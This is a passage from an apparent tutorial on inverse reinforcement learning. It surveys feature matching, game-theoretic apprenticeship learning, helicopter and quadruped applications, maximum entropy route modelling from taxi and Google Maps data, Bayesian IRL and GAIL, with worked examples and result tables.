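- **Nice:** avoid collisions above all, and prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off the road.
- **Nasty:** hit as many cars as possible.
- **Right lane nice:** stay in the right lane, but leave the road to avoid hitting cars there.
- **Right lane nasty:** drive off the road on the right, but return to hit cars in the right lane.
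- **Middle lane:** stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars, hitting any that are in the way.

The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and a person then chose one of the resulting policies by inspection. Abbeel and Ng report that the learned driver reproduced the style in every case. The table gives their results for the nice and nasty drivers. The position figures in each behaviour column add up to 1, so they can be read as shares of the time.

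| Feature | Nice: expert | Nice: learned | Nice: weight | Nasty: expert | Nasty: learned | Nasty: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Off road, left | 0.0000 | 0.0004 | −0.0439 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1098 |
| Left lane | 0.1325 | 0.0904 | 0.0077 | 0.0633 | 0.1045 | 0.0092 |
| Middle lane | 0.2033 | 0.2287 | 0.0078 | 0.4667 | 0.3196 | 0.0487 |
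| Right lane | 0.5983 | 0.6041 | 0.0318 | 0.4700 | 0.5759 | 0.0576 |
| Off road, right | 0.0658 | 0.0764 | −0.0035 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.0056 |

The nice driver never hit anything, and the learned weight for collisions is −0.0767. The nasty driver was in collision about 12% of the time, and the learned weight is 0.2340, by far the largest in that column. The policy learned from the nasty driver is in collision even more often, about 13% of the time, although it spends much less time in the middle lane.

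Nobody specified a true reward, so Abbeel and Ng could not measure how well the learned drivers scored on it. Their theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights either, but they find that the weights generally make intuitive sense. We can check the weights against the written description of each style. For the nice driver, the weights have the correct signs, and the right lane has the highest weight. But the middle and left lanes have almost identical weights, although the driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left. The penalty for leaving the road on the left is more than 12 times the penalty for leaving it on the right, a distinction the description doesn't make. The driver left the road only on the right during the two-minute demonstration, so the weights seem to reflect what happened in the demonstration as well as the driver's goals.

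The close match in behaviour is also partly due to the person who chose among the policies. That person knew which style to look for, information that the 1,200 samples do not contain.

The two drivers share the same road, features and algorithm, and differ only in their demonstrations. Nothing in the method marks collisions as bad, so it learns whatever goal the demonstrator appears to have. It would also reproduce the collisions of a driver who was trying to avoid other cars and kept failing.

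### Doing better than the expert

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire pointed out that a machine that matches the expert's features performs almost the same as the expert, even when the expert performs badly. Their remedy is to specify which features are good. They define every feature so that more of it is better, for instance "not in a collision", and require the feature weights to be zero or positive and to add up to 1.

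They then treat learning as a game. The apprentice chooses a policy or a mixture of policies, ψ, and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst beside the expert. The best result that the apprentice can guarantee is

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\, \min_{w}\, \left[\, w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \,\right]$$

The value v* can't be negative, because the apprentice could always copy the expert. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, v* is positive, and the apprentice does better than the expert whatever the true weights are.

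The algorithm starts with equal feature weights and finds the best policy for them. It then lowers the weights of features on which that policy does well compared with the expert, raises the others and repeats. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from every round. With 15 features and the accuracy used above, the proven upper bound is about 44,000 rounds, not much below the 52,000 for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. With 1,000 features, the bound is about 112,000 rounds, compared with 5.2 million for theirs.

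Abbeel and Ng's loop is also structured as a game, like the one in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, where one player learns to tell the imitator from the expert and the other learns to fool it. A player who responds only to the opponent's last move can end up repeating the same cycle of moves, which is why Abbeel and Ng keep every earlier policy on the list.

Syed and Schapire compared their method with the projection algorithm in a similar driving simulator with three speeds. A "fast" expert drove at top speed without caring about collisions and averaged 1.1 collisions per second. The projection algorithm copied this exactly, while Syed and Schapire's method drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A "bad" expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection algorithm copied that too, including the 2.23 collisions per second, while their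 method drove at medium speed, hit nothing and stayed on the road.

Syed and Schapire also ran their method without any expert, and the apprentice again drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road. So with the bad expert, the good driving came from the signs they had supplied, and the demonstration added nothing visible. If the designer isn't sure of a feature's sign, they recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature brings v* down to zero, and the apprentice goes back to mimicking the expert.

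Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the repeated rounds with a single linear program. Its unknowns are the occupancy measure x(s, a), the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. These numbers must be consistent with the way the task works:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \alpha(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,P_{s'a'}(s)$$

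The left side counts visits to s. On the right, α(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum counts arrivals from elsewhere. Any non-negative numbers x(s, a) that satisfy this equation describe a policy that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. Feature totals are linear in x, so the program can maximize the policy's smallest lead over the expert on any feature. The result is a single policy instead of a mixture.

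On a grid of 256 by 256 squares, the linear program took 589 seconds, against 1,470 for the fastest version of the game method. On a smaller grid with 2,304 features, it took 11 seconds, against at least 1,128 for the game method. But it produced worse driving. Syed and colleagues trained both methods on three experts, each ideal by one feature and mediocre by the other two, and scored the results with 10,000 randomly chosen sets of weights. When the expert cared only about avoiding collisions, the average scores were 6.32 for the expert, 7.26 for the linear program and 8.76 for the game method. The two methods have identical guarantees, which therefore don't predict this difference. Syed and colleagues suggest that when several policies are better than the expert, the linear program chooses poorly among them.

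Neither method beat any of these experts when scored by the expert's own weights, because each expert was already optimal by that measure. The methods did better only when scored by goals the expert was not pursuing. Calling a method "better than the expert" therefore assumes that the designer knows something about good driving that the demonstrations don't show, which is reasonable for collisions.

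### A real helicopter

On a real machine, a bad guess about the reward can cause a crash. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used a 13-pound radio-controlled helicopter and a reward with 24 features, which penalized things like position errors and abrupt control changes. They recorded a human pilot and ran the 2004 algorithm to find the weights. Many of the intermediate weights were unsafe to fly. The living room example shows how this can happen, since its first guess gave the door a negative weight.

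They applied the algorithm's idea by hand, comparing the helicopter's flight with the pilot's and adjusting the weights of the features that differed most. For the forward flip, they spent about an hour finding weights that worked in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it never did in the pilot's flips, so they raised the penalty for changing the controls. With this approach they achieved the first autonomous low-speed flips and rolls, as well as "funnels", in which the helicopter flies sideways in a steep circle with its nose or tail towards the centre. In the tail-in funnel, it kept to an average (root mean square) position error of 1.5 metres for twelve circuits. Expert pilots can keep that accuracy for one or two circuits at most.

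This is evidence that comparing features with an expert's is a useful way to design a reward. It is weaker evidence for the algorithm, because people chose the final weights.

Four years later, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, inferred the pilot's intended path rather than the reward weights. They collected about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre and typically used the best five. Their model treats each flight as a noisy copy of one intended path, flown a little too fast in some places and too slow in others. The program alternates between lining up the flights in time and estimating the path, which must also agree with a model of how the helicopter moves. The researchers can add advice, such as that a flip should stay in one place. The reward then penalizes departures from the inferred path, and a fairly wide range of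 weights works.

During in-place rolls, the helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres for the earlier controller, which followed a path specified by hand. In the "tic-toc", the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Every attempt to specify that path by hand had failed, but the helicopter flew the inferred path successfully on the first try. The pilot agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

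This comes closer to recovering the pilot's intention than copying does, because it removes his slips, but only those that vary from flight to flight. If he made the same mistake every time, and no advice corrected it, the program would treat the mistake as part of what he intended.

### A robot dog on rough ground

Even an expert finds it hard to specify every footstep that LittleDog, a small four-legged robot built by Boston Dynamics, should take across rocky ground. *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion* (Kolter, Abbeel and Ng, 2007) divides the task in two. The teacher draws a rough path for the robot's body and, separately, marks the best foothold in a few small areas. The reward of a body position is the average reward of the footholds that go with it, so the same weights determine the reward at both levels. The program looks for small weights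 that rank the teacher's path above other paths and each chosen foothold above the others within reach, with some allowance for mistakes. The foothold labels are in effect comparisons, since the teacher picks the best of several options without having to walk the robot across.

In lecture slides, Abbeel and Ng report that the robot walked across only one fairly simple board in training, and the teacher labelled the best body path and about 20 footholds. The program learned weights for 25 features from these labels and then planned routes over new terrain. Kolter and colleagues report crossings in 30 to 35 seconds, compared with 39 seconds for the fastest team in public evaluations on comparable terrain, though they caution that direct comparison is difficult.

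The weights carried over to new boards because the features describe things that every board has, such as the slope and roughness of the ground under each foot. A recorded sequence of steps would have been useless on a new board. It is harder to say how much of the robot's speed came from the learned reward. *The Stanford LittleDog* (Kolter and Ng, 2010) describes a later version of the system that relies on rapid recovery and replanning as well as on learning.

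## Taxi drivers, route choice and the maximum entropy model

A commuter can drive to her office by three routes, which take 10, 11 and 13 minutes. Over ten mornings she takes the 10-minute route six times, the 11-minute route three times and the 13-minute route once, for an average of 10.6 minutes. If travel time is the only feature, only a reward of zero makes all three choices optimal.

A machine that matches feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng's does, can still reproduce her average, but in many different ways. Taking the 10-minute route 80% of the time and the 13-minute route 20% of the time averages 10.6 minutes. Taking the 10-minute route 40% of the time and the 11-minute route 60% of the time gives the same average. Each of these mixtures leaves out a route that she used. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out that this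 ambiguity arises whenever the demonstrations are less than optimal, and that earlier work offered no method for resolving it.

### The distribution with the greatest entropy

They choose the probability distribution over routes that has the greatest entropy among those that match the features. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, from zero when one route is certain to its maximum when all routes are equally likely. The 80–20 mixture has an entropy of 0.50 and the 40–60 mixture 0.67, while the highest possible entropy for an average of 10.6 minutes is 0.90.

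The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed this principle in 1957. Any other matching distribution would favour some routes for reasons that the features don't support. Gleave and Toyer (2022) mention another justification in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If an adversary can choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data, predicting with the maximum entropy distribution minimises the expected penalty for bad predictions.

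To find this distribution, let f_ζ be the list of feature totals for a path ζ, and let f̃ be the average of these totals over the demonstrations. The task is to maximize −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), while Σ P(ζ) f_ζ equals f̃ and the probabilities add up to 1. Attaching a multiplier θ to the first constraint and ν to the second, and setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero, gives

$$-\ln P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta \cdot f_\zeta + \nu = 0$$

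and therefore

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} \exp(\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'})$$

This is the Boltzmann-rational model applied to whole paths, with θ · f_ζ as the total reward of a path. The derivation introduced the weights θ as multipliers that enforce the feature match, without assuming that the driver has a reward. Gleave and Toyer consider it only "somewhat" justified to read them as reward weights. Their justification is that the resulting calculation looks very much like ordinary planning.

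With a reward of −1 a minute, the three routes get probabilities proportional to exp(−10), exp(−11) and exp(−13), or about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Each extra minute makes a route about 2.7 times less likely. Only the differences matter, so routes of 60, 61 and 63 minutes would get the same three probabilities, although a commuter might care less about an extra minute on an hour-long trip.

### Fitting the weights

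The best weights are those that make the demonstrated paths most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

$$L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \ln Z(\theta)$$

The derivative of ln Z(θ) is the average of f_ζ under the model, so

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

The gradient is the expert's feature totals minus the model's. With a weight of −1 a minute, the model's average trip takes 10.36 minutes and the commuter's takes 10.6, so the gradient is about +0.24 and the weight should move towards zero. The two averages agree when the weight is about −0.61 a minute. The model then gives the three routes probabilities of 59%, 32% and 9%, close to her actual 60%, 30% and 10%.

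If each action in a given state always has the same outcome, this procedure can't get stuck at a local optimum. When it finishes, the model's expected feature counts match the demonstrator's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

### Adding up every route in a city

A city has far too many routes to list, so the algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues works backwards from the destination. It gives each road segment a number, the sum of exp(reward) over all routes from there to the destination. The destination gets 1. For any other segment, the algorithm takes each possible turn, multiplies exp(reward) for that step by the number of the segment it leads to, and adds up the results. Each turn's share of this sum is the probability that the driver makes that turn. A second pass works forwards from the origin, using these probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each segment.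 Multiplying these visits by the segments' features and adding up the results gives the model's term in the gradient.

Ziebart and colleagues use a small example to show how the maximum entropy model differs from older models. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. At A, the driver chooses between a direct road and one that later forks into two. The backward pass gives the forking road twice the total of the direct road, so each route has a probability of one third. In the older models, the driver chooses each turn according to the best route that follows it. Both roads look equally good from A, so the direct route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. These models give different percentages for the trip back from B to A. Because of this effect, called label bias, the best route may not be the most probable one in the older models.

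Because the maximum entropy model counts each whole route separately, dividing one road on the map into two nearly identical lanes raises the predicted probability that a driver takes that road, even though the driver has no new reason to. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem.

Loops cause further trouble, because a driver could circle the block forever. Suppose every junction offers two onward roads and each segment lowers a path's reward by c. With every segment, the number of paths doubles and the weight of each path is multiplied by exp(−c). If c is below about 0.69, the number of paths grows faster than their weights shrink, so the total weight of all paths is infinite. For their taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues considered only a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which saved computing time and limited such loops.

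### When the outcome depends on chance

The formula for P(ζ) assumes that the driver controls which path results. Gleave and Toyer explain what goes wrong when this is false, using an example simplified from Ziebart's 2010 thesis. The same problem can arise when a driver chooses between two routes. A safe route always takes 12 minutes, while a shortcut across a drawbridge takes 5 minutes if the bridge is down and 30 if it is up. The bridge is up half the time, so the shortcut averages 17.5 minutes and a driver who dislikes delay should take the safe route.

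The model makes impossible predictions if it accounts for chance by multiplying exp(reward) for each path by the probability of that path's chance events. With a reward of −1 per minute, the lucky crossing gets 0.5 × exp(−5), about 550 times as much as the safe route's exp(−12). The model therefore predicts that the driver will take the shortcut and find the bridge down 99.8% of the time, even though the bridge is down only half the time. No weight on travel time gives the safe route a probability above about 53%, so the model can't explain a driver who sensibly takes it every day.

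The error comes from maximizing the wrong entropy. The entropy of a path has one part that comes from the driver's choices and another that comes from the world, and maximizing the sum favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Maximum causal entropy IRL maximizes only the part due to the driver's choices. In this version, the driver's policy comes from

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{sa}(s')\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

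$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

This is ordinary planning with the maximum over actions replaced by a "soft" maximum. Each action's value, Q, now averages over what might happen after it. Without discounting, Q is −17.5 for the shortcut and −12 for the safe route, so the driver takes the safe route 99.6% of the time. The gradient is still the expert's feature totals minus the model's.

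The two versions are identical when nothing depends on chance. The correction therefore makes no difference to the taxi study, which treats the result of every turn in the road network as certain.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the data to a map with over 300,000 road segments and divided it into about 13,000 trips. After discarding the roughly 30% that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and the other 7,403 for testing.

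The reward had 22 features. Some measured the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and on roads with each number of lanes. The others counted the times the driver went straight, left, right, hard left or hard right. The weights were the same for all drivers and destinations.

The test was to predict a driver's route from its start and end. One baseline chose the fastest route based on each road's speed. Another, maximum margin planning, looked for weights under which the driver's route beat the alternatives by a clear margin. The third was the older action-based model, from which the researchers took either the most probable route or the lowest-cost one.

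| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy model was significantly better than every baseline, but most of the improvement came from learning any weights at all. The action-based model, which also learned weights, gained 5.4 of the 6.4 percentage points in matched distance. The maximum entropy model also gave the drivers' routes nearly three times the probability that the action-based model did, on a geometric average.

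The researchers also converted the learned costs to seconds by fixing the speed of interstate driving at 65 miles an hour. Each road segment, for example, carried a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds, which counted against routes made up of many short roads. These values in seconds are ratios of weights, which are easier to identify than the weights themselves. If drivers chose twice as consistently, every weight would double, but the extra seconds they would drive to avoid a turn would stay the same.

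The model can also infer where a driver is going. Suppose a driver has two equally likely destinations, each 10 minutes away by a single route, one to the west and one to the east. After the driver has gone west for four minutes, the western destination is 6 minutes away and the eastern one is 14. If each minute of driving has a reward of −1, then by Bayes' rule the western destination is about 3,000 times as likely as the eastern one. Ziebart and colleagues tested this kind of inference with five places around the city. A destination is a goal in the ordinary sense, and unlike a set of weights, it can be checked against where the taxi stopped.

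### From one city to the world's roads

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a road network with 200 million states. At this scale, learning a reward has a practical advantage over learning a policy. The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a policy has to specify a turn for every combination of junction and destination, whereas a reward needs only one number for each step. Google can calculate these numbers in advance, store them and use an ordinary search for the best path when someone asks for directions.

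Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), treats the driver as choosing among all possible paths for the first H steps and following the single best path after that. Setting H to infinity gives the maximum entropy model, setting it to 1 gives the action-based model, and setting it to 0 gives maximum margin planning. They got the best routes with H = 10, and training was 70% faster than with the maximum entropy model. They suggest people may plan this way too, considering many options for the next stretch and planning only roughly beyond it.

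To make the computation feasible, they divided the world into regions with separate reward models and merged road segments that offered no choice of turn. Training the final model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor. The data came from two weeks of Google Maps navigation trips, with identifying details removed. They used about 110 million trips for training and 10 million for testing.

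The main measure was how often the best route under the learned reward exactly matched the route the person took. The existing method used predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the learned reward raised exact matches from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. The average overlap between predicted and actual routes rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%, so many of the new exact matches were probably routes the old method had already got mostly right.

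For two-wheelers such as scooters and mopeds, the reported gain was 24.1%. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, a company blog post, describes both gains as global, but the two-wheeler test covered only nine metropolitan areas because worldwide data were unavailable. The researchers compared the different methods in the same nine areas:

| Method | Driving: exact matches | Two-wheelers: exact matches |
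|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| RHIP, weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| RHIP, separate reward for every road segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Action-based, full reward model | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Maximum entropy, full reward model | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| RHIP, full reward model | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The full reward model combines a small neural network with a separate reward for every road segment. With this model, the choice of algorithm matters very little. RHIP beats the next-best method by 0.23 percentage points for driving and 0.18 for two-wheelers, with p-values of 0.051 and 0.122. Neither p-value meets the usual threshold of 0.05, though Barnes and colleagues call the differences significant and their estimates conservative. For two-wheelers, the action-based model beats maximum entropy, so removing label bias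 brought no visible benefit.

All these figures come from offline tests on recorded trips. Barnes also mentions live A/B experiments, in which some users get the new routes and others the old ones, and reports "intuitive wins" without figures. The offline results show that the learned reward predicts routes better, but not whether people who follow its suggestions arrive sooner or are happier with the journey.

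### Do the weights describe what drivers want?

The methods in both studies cannot distinguish a preference from a habit that leads to the same route. The inferred reward is the same whether a driver takes the ring road because she enjoys it or because she has never tried the alternative. The maximum entropy model allows for random lapses, but if most drivers overlook a good road, it treats the road as unattractive.

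The reward may also reflect what drivers know about the world. In a short abstract with the same title as the 2008 paper, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey report that their recommended routes use some of the taxi drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic. Since the 22 features don't include traffic or the time of day, the model can represent such a trick only as a dislike of certain kinds of road. A driver who avoids a road only at rush hour therefore appears to somewhat dislike similar roads at midnight too. The 25 drivers also share one set of weights, which may not describe any of them.

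Google took this further by learning separate rewards for road segments. In the nine areas, these rewards raised exact matches for driving by 6.5 percentage points over the hand-tuned method, compared with 2.8 for the weighted sum of features. But the separate rewards often correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, Google Maps sent drivers on a long, narrow detour because a road was marked as private due to a gate. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through it, so the algorithm learned a large positive reward for that segment. In Spokane, it learned a large negative reward for a segment blocked by flexible posts, which the map wrongly showed as drivable.

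These corrections are useful, but they differ from the drivers' goals. The drivers in Nottingham drove past the gate because they wanted a shorter trip and knew that the road was open. If someone locked the gate, their goal would stay the same, but the model would keep recommending the road until Google retrained it or corrected the map. A reward learned for one segment also cannot be applied to a road built later. The rewards carry over to new destinations on the same map, which is what Google needs, but much of their accuracy depends on that map.

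The trips Google collected are harder to interpret as preferences because people using navigation often go where the app tells them, so some of the demonstrations reflect Google's earlier routing. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that even after careful filtering, the system will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' "true latent preferences".

### Bayesian IRL and the case for caution

The maximum entropy model assigns probabilities to paths but learns a single set of reward weights, whereas Bayesian IRL assigns probabilities to reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate this with a task in which an expert keeps returning to one part of a small network of states. A high reward at any of three states would explain the behaviour, and choosing one would leave out the other two explanations.

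Their method starts with a prior, P(R), which gives the probability of each reward before any observations. After seeing the expert take actions a₁, …, a_k in states s₁, …, s_k, it updates the prior to a posterior:

$$P(R \mid \text{observations}) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} Q^*(s_i, a_i, R)\Big)\, P(R)$$

Here Q* is the action value, and α plays the same role as the rationality parameter β. In the living room example, which had only two possible rewards, this kind of update raised the probability of a high rug penalty from 50% to 69% after one detour.

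The prior makes explicit what other methods assume through a rule of thumb. Ramachandran and Amir prove that if the expert's policy is optimal and completely known, Ng and Russell's linear program returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards close to zero. For a task with a few valuable goals, they suggest a prior that puts most of its probability near the lowest and highest possible rewards.

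With many states, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through the possible rewards. At each step it considers a slightly different reward and moves to it with a probability that depends on how well that reward explains the data. The rewards it visits form a sample from the posterior. In simulated tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, the average of the sample was much closer to the true reward than the reward found by Ng and Russell's algorithm, and it led to better policies. The simulated experts were deliberately imperfect, which suits a method that allows for mistakes.

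However, according to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Choi and Kim showed in 2011 that the average reward can imply a policy that contradicts the expert's behaviour, because the average includes many improbable rewards that don't fit that behaviour. They proposed using the single most probable reward instead. Barnes and colleagues did this in their action-based baseline, so the baseline did not represent uncertainty about the reward.

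That record can matter a great deal for a cautious machine. Suppose a machine has seen a driver avoid a mountain road. It assigns a 90% probability to a mild dislike, worth 2 minutes of extra driving, and 10% to a fear of heights, worth 60 minutes. On the next trip, the mountain road would save 10 minutes. The average dislike is worth 7.8 minutes, so taking the road has an expected benefit of 2.2 minutes.

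Ramachandran and Amir prove that, for any posterior, planning with the average reward gives the smallest expected loss, as in Lazzati and Metelli's method. A machine that only minimizes expected loss can therefore discard the rest of the posterior, and it will take the frightened driver over the mountain. Keeping the full posterior makes the machine more careful only if it uses the posterior for more than computing the average.

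One such use is to optimize the conditional value at risk, which is the average result in the worst cases. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) cites work that does this with a distribution over rewards. In the worst 10% of cases here, taking the mountain road is as bad as losing 50 minutes, so a machine that optimizes this measure would avoid it.

The machine could also ask which kind of driver it has. With the answer, it takes the mountain road 90% of the time, gaining 8 minutes each time, and avoids it otherwise. This raises the expected gain from 2.2 minutes to 7.2, so the question is worth asking if it takes the driver less than 5 minutes. Arora and Doshi describe a method based on this principle, which asks the expert for demonstrations in the states where the expert's action is most uncertain under the posterior.

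Computation limits how widely researchers can use these methods. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in relatively simple environments, while methods based on maximum causal entropy had scaled to much larger ones. Like feature matching, Bayesian IRL cannot infer a motive that no feature represents, and more observations can then lead it to assign increasing probability to a wrong motive.

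## Imitating simulated movement with an adversary

The maximum entropy model suits road maps because the junctions can be listed and the result of each turn is known. Neither is true of the simulated human body in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). The body's state is a list of 376 numbers and each action is a list of 17, all of them continuous. The learner has no equations for how the body moves, only a simulator to practise in.

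Ho and Ermon observe that researchers often judge an IRL method by how well the resulting policy behaves, and ask why the learner should then work out a reward first. Their method, GAIL, learns the policy directly by training it against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's.

### Two costs to avoid

Behavioural cloning also learns a policy directly, but its small errors can add up. Suppose a cloned driver takes the wrong action once in 1,000 steps in the situations the expert met, and that after its first mistake every later action is wrong too. On average, it takes about 4.9 wrong actions on a 100-step trip and about 18.8 on a 200-step trip, so doubling the trip's length nearly quadruples the number of wrong actions.

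Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded how much worse a clone can do than the expert. If the clone's error rate on the expert's states is ε, the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, and the task lasts T steps, the clone's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that on some tasks the excess does grow with the square of T.

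IRL compares whole runs, so a policy that drifts off course halfway through will match the expert poorly, and the learner can correct it. This takes a lot of computation, because a simulated body can need millions of steps of practice each time the learner looks for the best policy for a new reward.

### From inferring a cost to matching visits

Ho and Ermon work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. They start from maximum causal entropy IRL, but they let the cost c(s, a) be any function of state and action instead of a weighted sum of features. With so much freedom, a finite set of demonstrations would fit countless cost functions, so they add a regularizer, ψ(c), which penalizes some cost functions more than others. IRL then means solving

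$$\max_{c}\; -\psi(c) + \Big( \min_{\pi}\; -H(\pi) + E_{\pi}[c(s,a)] \Big) - E_{\pi_E}[c(s,a)]$$

Here π_E is the expert's policy, H(π) is the causal entropy of the policy π, and each expectation is a discounted total over a run. The minimum inside the brackets is the reinforcement learning problem. The whole expression is large when the expert's cost is low compared with that of any other policy.

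The occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a), the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s, simplifies this. A policy's expected cost is the sum of ρ_π(s, a)c(s, a) over all pairs, so the difference between the two expected costs is

$$\sum_{s,a} \big(\rho_{\pi}(s,a) - \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)\, c(s,a)$$

Because of the convexity of the problem, Ho and Ermon can swap the maximum and the minimum. They hold the policy fixed and look for the cost function that makes it look worst beside the expert, after paying the penalty ψ(c). The result of that search depends only on how the two sets of visits differ. Mathematicians call it the convex conjugate of ψ and write it ψ*. The policy that comes from doing IRL and then reinforcement learning is therefore the one that solves

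$$\min_{\pi}\; -H(\pi) + \psi^{*}(\rho_{\pi} - \rho_{\pi_E})$$

The cost function no longer appears. Inferring a cost and then optimizing it amounts to finding a policy that visits each state-action pair about as often as the expert does, and ψ determines how to measure the mismatch.

If ψ is constant, all cost functions are equally acceptable. The search can then assign an enormous cost wherever the learner's visits differ from the demonstrated ones, so the learner must match them exactly. The costs act as multipliers that enforce the match, as the weights did in the derivation for taxi routes. But an exact match is useless in practice, because four recorded runs of 50 steps cover only 200 points in a continuous space, and a learner that had to match them exactly could never go anywhere else.

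The older methods use a different ψ, which is zero for cost functions of an allowed form and infinite for the rest. If the allowed cost functions are weighted sums of features with a weight vector of length at most 1, the result is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. If the weights must instead be non-negative and add up to 1, the result is Syed and Schapire's game. Both methods can handle large tasks, but they ignore any difference in behaviour that the features don't describe.

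### A classification game

Ho and Ermon wanted a regularizer that permits any pattern of costs and still works with a finite sample. They chose

$$\psi_{GA}(c) = E_{\pi_E}\big[g(c(s,a))\big], \qquad g(x) = -x - \log(1 - e^{x}) \;\text{ for } x < 0$$

and an infinite penalty if any cost is zero or above. The penalty g is smallest when the cost is about −0.69 and grows without limit as the cost approaches zero, so a cost function that makes the expert's own behaviour expensive gets a heavy penalty.

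The formula looks arbitrary until we write the cost as c = log D, where D is a number between 0 and 1. The terms in c then cancel and leave

$$\psi_{GA}^{*}(\rho_{\pi} - \rho_{\pi_E}) = \max_{D}\; E_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + E_{\pi_E}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

This is the objective of an ordinary classifier that sees a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the learner. (Many later papers define D as the probability that they came from the expert.) For each pair, the best possible classifier outputs

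$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_{\pi}(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi}(s,a) + \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}$$

Where the expert visits a state–action pair three times as often as the learner, D is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, and the cost is log 0.25, about −1.39. Where the learner visits a pair three times as often as the expert, D is 0.75 and the cost is about −0.29. The learner minimises cost, so it shifts towards what the expert does more often. Up to a constant, the value of the game is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is at its minimum only when they are equal.

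At that point D is 0.5 and the cost is about −0.69 for every pair. Since nothing now distinguishes the learner from the expert, the regularizer alone determines the cost function, and its penalty g is smallest at this value. No one could train a new policy from this discriminator alone, because all policies whose runs last equally long would have the same total cost.

The costs before that point don't describe the expert's goal either. In the living room, suppose the learner walks straight across the rug while the person takes the detour. Discounted visits to the door are 0.656 for the learner and 0.531 for the person, so an ideal discriminator that sees only squares gives the door a cost of −0.59. The detour squares that the learner has never visited get a cost of minus infinity (a real network would give a large negative number). The person is walking to reach the door, but the learner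 already gets there, so training pushes it towards the bare floorboards of the detour. Later adversarial methods change the form of the discriminator to recover a usable reward.

GAIL alternates between the two networks:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly, raising its output on the learner's pairs and lowering it on the expert's.
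3. Adjust the policy slightly to reduce its expected total of log D, and start again.

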